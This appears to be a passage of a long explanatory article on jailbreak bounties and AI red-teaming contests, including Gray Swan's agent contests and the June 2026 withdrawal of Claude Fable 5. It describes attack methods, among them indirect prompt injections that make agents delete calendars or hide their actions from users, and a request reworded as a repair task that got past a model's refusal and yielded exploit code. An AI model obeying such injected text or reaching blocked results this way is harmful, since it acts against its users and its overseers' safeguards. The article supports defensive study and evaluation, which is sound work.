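| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

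Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system of early 2025.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final design were no better than the original, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage design, they would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak almost half the time. These figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent and the testers equally skilled. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions between tests, which makes the comparison less exact.

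Anthropic's claim that false refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, needs a similar qualification. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals seen in that sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the original design on real traffic and found that it refused 0.073%, so the improvement was closer to a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it.

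According to a footnote in the paper, outside experts found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, with a lot of effort and automated tools, although nobody in the bounty did. This result is more important for judging bounties, because a few skilled people succeeded where a larger group had failed, as in Anthropic's 2022 study.

An estimated 1,736 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for the final design. That is less than half the effort of the public challenge, which took more than five days to produce its first winner. In June 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos, and said the jailbreak that had prompted US government action was potentially narrow.

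### OpenAI's private biology bounties

OpenAI started paying for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, but it has kept the testing private. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September, but also required that the winning prompt not set off moderation.

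In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the challenge from ten questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. If the questions are equally hard, the shorter challenge is easier, since a prompt that works on each question 80% of the time would clear all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33%. But OpenAI may have chosen harder questions.

Three months later, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later models. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July.

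OpenAI's definition of universality is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires a single prompt that works from a clean chat. Anthropic's definition covers any strategy, including an automated one, that reliably works across a subject. A strategy that uses a different conversation to get each answer might therefore count as universal under Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

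Applicants to OpenAI's programmes give their name, affiliation and experience, and in 2025 they also had to submit a 150-word plan. OpenAI invites people it already trusts and selects others from the applicants. Everyone accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 and April 2026 programmes, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic vetted people for its private bounties, but anyone could join its public challenge. Anthropic published the number of winners, their names and the types of attack that worked. Participants in OpenAI's programmes can't release equivalent results themselves, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn whether anyone has won or how much effort it took. There are arguments for keeping the details of a biology jailbreak secret, but a count of attempts and successes would reveal much less than a working prompt.

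### Jailbreaks and OpenAI's security bounties

OpenAI also runs a security bug bounty, which pays for faults in its software. The programme excluded jailbreaks from early on. OpenAI wrote in the 2023 rules, quoted by TechTarget, that problems with a model's safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In November 2025, it also left jailbreaks out of its policy for adding entries to the public catalogue that security teams use to track vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025).

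A separate Safety Bug Bounty followed in March 2026. According to SecurityWeek, it uses the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions. It pays for prompt injections that make a user's AI agent do something harmful or leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, and OpenAI (2026) directs people who find them to its private campaigns. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix.

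The higher payments of November 2026 are for the security bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention extending them to jailbreaks. Before bonuses, OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for critical faults in products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Given the earlier exclusions, the increase almost certainly doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A researcher can therefore earn more than three times as much for the best software fault as for a universal biology jailbreak, and usually earns nothing for a narrow jailbreak.

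OpenAI's reason for the exclusion is partly right. Anthropic addressed the weaknesses in its first classifiers by redesigning the system over the following year, not with a quick patch. But it learned from the reports what to redesign, so a jailbreak can be worth paying for even if it can't be fixed individually.

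## The 2025 contest on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, send an email or buy something. Most of the attacks described so far produced forbidden text, which usually does little harm until somebody acts on it. An attack on an agent can make it take a forbidden action, such as sending an email, and the action may be complete before anyone reads the transcript.

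The attacker may also be someone other than the user, because agents read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, which exposes them to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public contest, calls such attacks indirect and those the user types into the chat direct. In one of the contest's indirect scenarios, a user asks a calendar assistant to find exercise events for a weekend. The attacker controls the description of one event in the search results and has to write it so that the assistant deletes the user's entire 2025 calendar. As with the recruiting tool that rated résumés, refusal training doesn't help much, because deleting appointments is a normal request when it comes from the user.

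### How the contest worked

The security company Gray Swan ran the contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on its Arena, a website where people compete to attack AI models (unrelated to LMSYS's rankings). The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Gray Swan's first contest, in autumn 2024, targeted chatbots and offered $40,000 in prizes. The company counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models.

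The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave an agent a job, a set of rules and some simulated tools, and specified the behaviour participants had to cause. For instance, they had to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records, or make a drug-selling agent charge $350 for insulin that the law capped at $35. Participants could try each scenario on 22 models, which appeared under code names so that opinions about companies would not affect which models they targeted.

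An automatic judge ruled on each attempt immediately. Where possible, the judge was a program that checked whether the agent had called the forbidden tool. Otherwise, three language models read the conversation and voted. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided $171,800 among several kinds of prize. The largest share went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and behaviour, with no extra credit for breaking the same combination twice. The contest also offered $300 to the first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on one model, $100 each to 50 newcomers, and a total of $10,000 to people who found harmless requests that the agents refused. Participants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them secret until 30 days after the contest ended.

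### Success per attempt and per behaviour

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations. The success rate per attempt was therefore

$$\frac{62{,}000}{1{,}800{,}000}\approx 3.4\%$$

or about one in 29. Yet participants caused every one of the 44 behaviours at least once on every model, so the success rate per behaviour was 100%.

Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model. The table shows ten of the 22.

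| Model | Attempts | Violations | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3 (added late) | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
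| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |
| All 22 models | 1,797,957 | 62,137 | 3.46% |

According to the paper, OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then participants had spent weeks finding attacks that worked on other models and could try them on o3. Gray Swan mentions another model that entered late, one of seven whose names it withheld at their developers' request.

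A success rate of 100% per behaviour is roughly what one would expect from a rate of 1.47% per attempt, given this many attempts. If people spread their attempts on the most robust model evenly across behaviours, each behaviour received about 2,500. A behaviour ten times harder to cause than the average would still have had a 97% chance of occurring at least once. The 100% therefore partly reflects how many attempts people made. It is still the more important number for a company whose agent holds medical records, because even one leak would be harmful.

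Some of the violations were also not real. The paper describes a participant who had to make an agent break its rule against writing in French and got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another persuaded the insulin-selling agent that the product was ten times more concentrated than usual, which made $350 seem fair. The judge accepted the submission, although the scenario required the agent to overcharge knowingly. Participants had reason to appeal only when the judge wrongly rejected their work, so the remaining errors probably make the agents look somewhat more vulnerable than they were.

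### How much did 2,000 people add?

The contest's 22 models and 44 behaviours made 968 combinations. The top five participants each broke 924 of them, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Their identical scores suggest that 924 was the most anyone could reach, perhaps because of the late arrivals. Each of the five alone therefore broke at least 95% of the combinations.

This counts against the argument that many amateurs find what a few experts miss. The crowd caused each combination about 64 times on average, and the ten best participants caused at least 14% of all violations. But nobody knew in advance who those ten would be. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company recruiting security experts would probably have overlooked. An open contest can therefore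 be a good way to find experts even if most participants add little. Gray Swan used the 2025 contest to recruit, offering the top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews with itself and UK AISI.

The repeated violations were useful too, because a developer that wants to train against an attack needs many examples of it. They were also cheap. The prizes came to less than ten cents per attempt, compared with about $1.50 for each attack by Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. (Neither figure includes staff or the cost of running the models.)

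### Direct and indirect attacks

The paper gives an average success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%. For leaks of confidential information the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%, and for forbidden content 4.8% and 15.9%.

These percentages cannot be shares of the 1.8 million attempts, because all of them are higher than the overall success rate of 3.4%. The paper gives 12.7% for both kinds of attack together and doesn't explain why this differs from 3.4%. The percentages may be averages across scenarios, which would give a scenario with few attempts as much weight as one with many. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is probably more reliable than either number, but it is still rough, because the two kinds of attack had different scenarios and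 some goals may have been easier.

Still, a large gap is plausible. When a user tells a shopping assistant that they are 14 and then asks for a gun, the request looks wrong, whereas an instruction in a log file for an agent to change some file permissions looks like ordinary technical work.

### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if it works on a model it was not written for. The organisers tested for transfer by rerunning successful attacks on each of the other models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's results, Zou puts the share that transferred at 15% to 50%.

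Attacks that had worked on the more robust models transferred best to other models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks were general enough that a participant could swap in a new goal and change little else. One such template, sent as a single message, caused 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

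Transfer makes it riskier to rely on a second model as a backup. Suppose each of two models lets through 3% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 0.09% of attacks would get past both. If half of the attacks that got past the first also got past the second, the figure would be 1.5%, about 17 times as high.

### Were larger models safer?

Larger models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, according to the paper, and did better on tests of ability, but attacks on it succeeded slightly more often. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but resisted attacks only a little better. Across all the models, the paper found that more capable ones were weakly inclined to resist transferred attacks, with many exceptions, and that robustness had little or no relationship to release date.

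Letting a model reason for longer made little difference either. It lowered the rate slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3-mini did slightly worse at its high setting. The developer mattered more, since Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates. This agrees with what Davies found for jailbreaks in general.

### From contest to benchmark

The organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They removed doubtful cases with a stricter judge, then took up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. This gave them 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 for 22 models, so almost every combination had five attacks that the stricter judge accepted. Judging errors therefore can't explain the contest's main result.

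They then ran the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour caused 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour caused nearly all of them in most models. These rates are far higher than 3.4% because every attack in the benchmark had already succeeded at least once.

The paper prints five scenarios in full and shortened examples of some attacks. The organisers planned to publish test cases but keep the leaderboard private and update it after later contests, to stop developers from training on known attacks and criminals from copying them. The sponsoring laboratories received the full set of attacks. Gray Swan, which sells its own defences, promised not to train them on these attacks.

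Later models did better on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, with a set of very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred attempts in 63%. Success rates against rival models were as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5 would be about 38% after ten attempts and above 99% after a hundred. The lower actual rates suggest that some targets are much harder than others, and that an attacker who has failed many times on a hard one will probably keep failing for a while.

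A fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test as developers learn to defend against it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to distinguish between them. New contests are one way to find attacks to replace the old ones.

### Attacks that the user cannot see

Gray Swan's next contest on agents had only indirect attacks, and each attack also had to make the agent hide what it had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users mostly read an agent's final answer and rarely its long record of tool calls. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant sorting emails mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model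 scored how well the final answer concealed it.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are upper limits for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But participants got only one message in each attempt and could not adapt it to the agent's response.

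Results per scenario had changed more since 2025. Participants broke all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 13 on Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the improvement may be because the later contest was smaller, with only about 12,000 attempts on Opus, and had a harder goal. But if every scenario had been equally easy to break, the roughly 60 successes against Opus would have been spread over about 30 scenarios, so Opus seems to have been vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others.

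Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, notes that the number of successful attacks kept rising at a steady rate and concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. That is true of the total, but the steady rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because they could succeed again by adapting an attack that already worked.

Attacks transferred less evenly between models than in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and some attackers may have tried theirs on weaker models first. Even so, the strongest model seems to be the best place to look for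 attacks that work across models, which gives both contest organisers and criminals a reason to concentrate on it.

The most general attack presented the conversation as a simulation that the attacker controlled. Versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant wrote all 63 versions. The next three most general templates also came from one person each. This resembles the pattern in 2025, when a handful of people could break nearly everything, and the crowd may have been useful mainly because it included such people.

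Because attacks that work on one model may transfer to others, Dziemian and colleagues released the scenarios and the judging software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while UK AISI and its American counterpart received everything.

This protects the stronger models but leaves outside researchers with a sample of attacks that no closed model fell for. *CT0* (2026), which used the 95 attacks to test a small model specialised for cybersecurity, warns that they don't represent what a deployed agent would face. The specialised model tried to carry out the attacker's action more often than a general-purpose model of similar type, and a guard placed in front of it flagged only 25 of the 95. A poor score on these attacks is informative, but a good one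 would be little evidence that a defence could stop stronger attacks.

### One agent, 6,000 emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a hobby project in which Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If attacks had succeeded at the 0.5% rate that Opus 4.5 had in Gray Swan's contest, one would expect about 30 leaks.

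The model was newer, and Anthropic had trained it to resist such attacks, but the conditions also favoured the defence. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers learned almost nothing from a failure, whereas Gray Swan's participants saw each response and could refine their next attempt. At first, the assistant also processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. The test also covered only one scenario, with an obviously sensitive target. Participants in the contest had failed to break 24 of the 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5, so one unbroken scenario is not surprising.

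### The relaunched Arena

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. In *Latest News*, Gray Swan calls this its largest prize pool yet. The company does not appear to have published the results by early December.

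Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In 2024 a clever participant could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbot within about a day. Attacking an agent can take more technical skill, because it may require planting hidden text on a website or an image in a forum. The Arena's chat community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members interested. The new site therefore has exercises for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

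Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, includes results from a later contest, Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November. Across 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rate was about a fifth of the lowest in spring 2025, while the highest was above the highest then. The tasks were different and Gray Swan may have counted attempts differently, so this comparison doesn't measure progress precisely. But the highest rate was about 38 times the lowest, compared with about four times in 2025.

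## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Contests such as Gray Swan's measure how often attacks succeed, but not how much harm one success could do. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models came off the market because of a disagreement over how much harm a single jailbreak could do. The US government treated the jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon, as a threat to national security, while Anthropic and many security professionals considered it minor.

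### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic was cautious because of the model's hacking ability. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos could find several software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help, and that it was the first model to complete both test ranges that UK AISI uses to measure hacking.

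The Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days. Their findings reached the Trump administration, including through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting between Jassy and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, after which President Trump approved the restrictions. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic. (Amazon offers Fable 5 to its own cloud customers and is also a Glasswing partner, so it was hardly a hostile outsider.)

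The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Under these rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as an export even if that person never leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users but kept its other models available.

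On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days. The model had been on sale for three days before its withdrawal.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired the flaws when the researchers asked for repairs instead. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, through a manual process with several steps.

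An attacker could use the same approach because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it. Anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was.

On 12 June Anthropic described the findings as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. This may have been one of the scripts that Moussouris mentioned, since a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. But the first statement left out this code, which is more useful to a criminal than a description of the flaw.

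Moussouris argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it. This is doubtful as a claim about definitions. Fable 5 refused a request and then, when it was reworded, did much of what the refusal was meant to prevent, which meets the definition Wei and colleagues used in *Jailbroken*. Her stronger point is that the model ought to perform the forbidden task anyway. Even a real jailbreak does no harm if the safeguard was blocking something harmless.

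### The case for the controls

The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak, so outsiders know the government's reasoning mainly from unnamed sources in the press.

According to CyberScoop, the reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and another security researcher alarmed the administration. Officials concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. Their reasoning about access is sound, because the method required no unusual skill or equipment, but it doesn't establish what an adversary would gain.

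Officials could have made a better argument by pointing to what the underlying model could do. Anthropic had admitted at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. In 2023, jailbreaking a chatbot that way would have produced a lot of offensive or dangerous text, but with a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack, it could let many more people attack hospitals or banks. A government that waits for proof of such a jailbreak may not get it until an attack happens. On this view, a bypass in the first week was a warning, and it made sense to stop and check.

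How much of a warning it was depends on how often models without a serious weakness get jailbroken in their first week. Suppose that 99% of models with an undiscovered universal jailbreak show a minor one within a week of release, and that 95% of models without a universal jailbreak do so as well. Finding a minor jailbreak then multiplies the odds that a universal one exists by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.95}\approx 1.04$$

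which is almost no change. The percentages are invented, but people have found narrow jailbreaks in nearly every chat model since ChatGPT, usually very soon after release. The Amazon report therefore gave officials little reason to think Fable 5 worse than they had thought on the day it came out.

Other evidence suggested that the safeguards were strong. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department that imposed the controls, later tested both the safeguards in place on 12 June and those from after the episode. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

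The dispute was also partly about Anthropic's response. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the company's decision to bring in Moussouris may have raised tensions and helped bring on the controls. The administration reportedly saw her as a "radical Democrat". It didn't help that Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency whom Trump had fired after the 2020 election, vouched for her analysis on social media. These tensions may help to explain why the government acted so fast, though they have no bearing on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

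### The case against them

Anthropic's main reply was that other models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It also asked eight models to produce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight did, including the small Haiku 4.5. Removing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere without a jailbreak.

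These tests support Anthropic on what the researchers had obtained, but they are weaker evidence about what the technique could obtain. The flaws were known or planted, and ordinary models could find them, so the tests couldn't show whether the same request would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only it can find. Anthropic doesn't describe a test of the technique on much harder code, which would have been the most direct way to settle the disagreement. A classifier might well have blocked the technique there, but the argument about weaker models doesn't establish that it would.

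Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials went further in talks with the administration, denying that the jailbreak showed any flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. That denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later account, in which the company calls the technique a bypass and describes a new classifier to stop it.

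Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so Anthropic argued that if one were enough to justify a recall, almost all new releases would stop. This is a good argument against the rule, though an official could answer that the rule need only cover models with exceptional hacking ability. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

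Moussouris, a former Microsoft security expert who had held two government advisory roles, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the report. She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed vulnerability, because any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, so she wasn't a fully independent reviewer, but its tests on other models are consistent with her reading. Willison found the government's position absurd for a similar reason, since security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

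About 100 security professionals, including employees of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that taking good tools away from defenders is dangerous while Chinese models are improving quickly. They also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and the model's results on UK AISI's test ranges suggest a real lead. The signatories' narrower point, that several other models could have performed the reviews in the Amazon report, is more convincing and would have been enough for their argument.

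Later tests suggest that Fable 5 was an odd model to single out. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Fable 5's safeguards held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so this was not the version that the government restricted.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. Cybersecurity is hard to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In early July, Anthropic published a list, divided into four categories, of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

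| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
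| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin consists mostly of the low-risk category, along with some benign requests. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks, and dangerous requests normally score above 0.6. A developer who sets the blocking limit at 0.6 will miss a dangerous request if an attacker's wording lowers its score to 0.5. With a limit of 0.3, the same trick fails and the attacker must find a better one. But the lower limit also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. People in the security community were already joking about Fable 5's unusually wide margin on launch day.

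Anthropic can also use the margin to rank jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor jailbreak stays within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can't do much else with it. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks.

A wide margin therefore tends to increase the number of reported jailbreaks, because each harmless behaviour that a developer blocks is one more that somebody can unblock and report. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to review ordinary code for flaws, as it allowed Opus to, the Amazon researchers would have had no restriction to get around. Counting jailbreaks can make a cautious developer look careless, but this doesn't make the margin a bad idea.

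Most of what the researchers obtained was low-risk or benign by Anthropic's own list, which counts fixing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to defend as low-risk, because writing exploits is in the high-risk category, which the classifiers should block. Anthropic can reply that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same code, so it had little value to an attacker. That is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but the classifier still let through at least one output of a kind that Anthropic intended to stop.

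### The repair and its cost

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that changing a tenth of the words in a prompt could undo much of a repair. Retrying the same request will probably help an attacker less, because the classifier is likely to block it every time, and Anthropic monitors for long runs of blocked requests.

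Moussouris had predicted that a repair would weaken the model for defenders, and to some extent it did. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't publish a rate, but even a low one could affect many people, because so few requests to repair code come from attackers. If attackers sent 1,000 of every million such requests, a classifier that caught 99% of theirs and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 990 requests from attackers and 9,990 harmless ones.

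Anthropic limits the damage by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and telling the user. A programmer still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. An attacker might get one too, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found all the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The fix therefore doesn't prevent attackers from getting the kind of help described in the report. It can stop people from using the reported method to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has, which makes sense if the worry is about harder flaws than those the researchers tried.

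If the finding was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the fix was a poor technical choice, because it blocks more legitimate work to stop something other models do freely. It was easier to justify as a step needed to make Fable 5 available again. Anthropic has said it will refine the classifier to reduce false positives.

### Four measures of severity

When Anthropic and the government disagreed, they had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. Software security has had a scale for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposed jailbreak scale on CVSS. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company announced the proposal on 30 June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners,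 and had published a draft by 3 July.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four measures. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that helps only beginners, and the score falls if an expert has to pick the good answers from many bad ones. **Breadth** is the number of targets or tasks on which the same technique works, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique already public gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

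Anthropic adds the four scores together and converts the total to a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. On a scale of this kind, adding scores is roughly the same as multiplying risks. If g, r, e and d are the four scores and each extra point multiplies the risk by b, then

$$b^{\,g+r+e+d}=b^{g}\times b^{r}\times b^{e}\times b^{d}$$

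A score of zero then multiplies the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. This makes sense for discoverability, because a secret technique can still do terrible harm if it gets out. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new shouldn't count as serious, however easy it is to use, so Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Assessors cannot lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible in the near future, or if combining the jailbreak with others makes it worse.

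Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same behaviour today is at level zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

### Scoring the Amazon report

Anthropic's draft gives no score for the jailbreak that prompted it, but the public facts allow a rough one.

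| Measure | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and eight reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | Worked on several flaws, but mostly for one kind of task | Low to middling |
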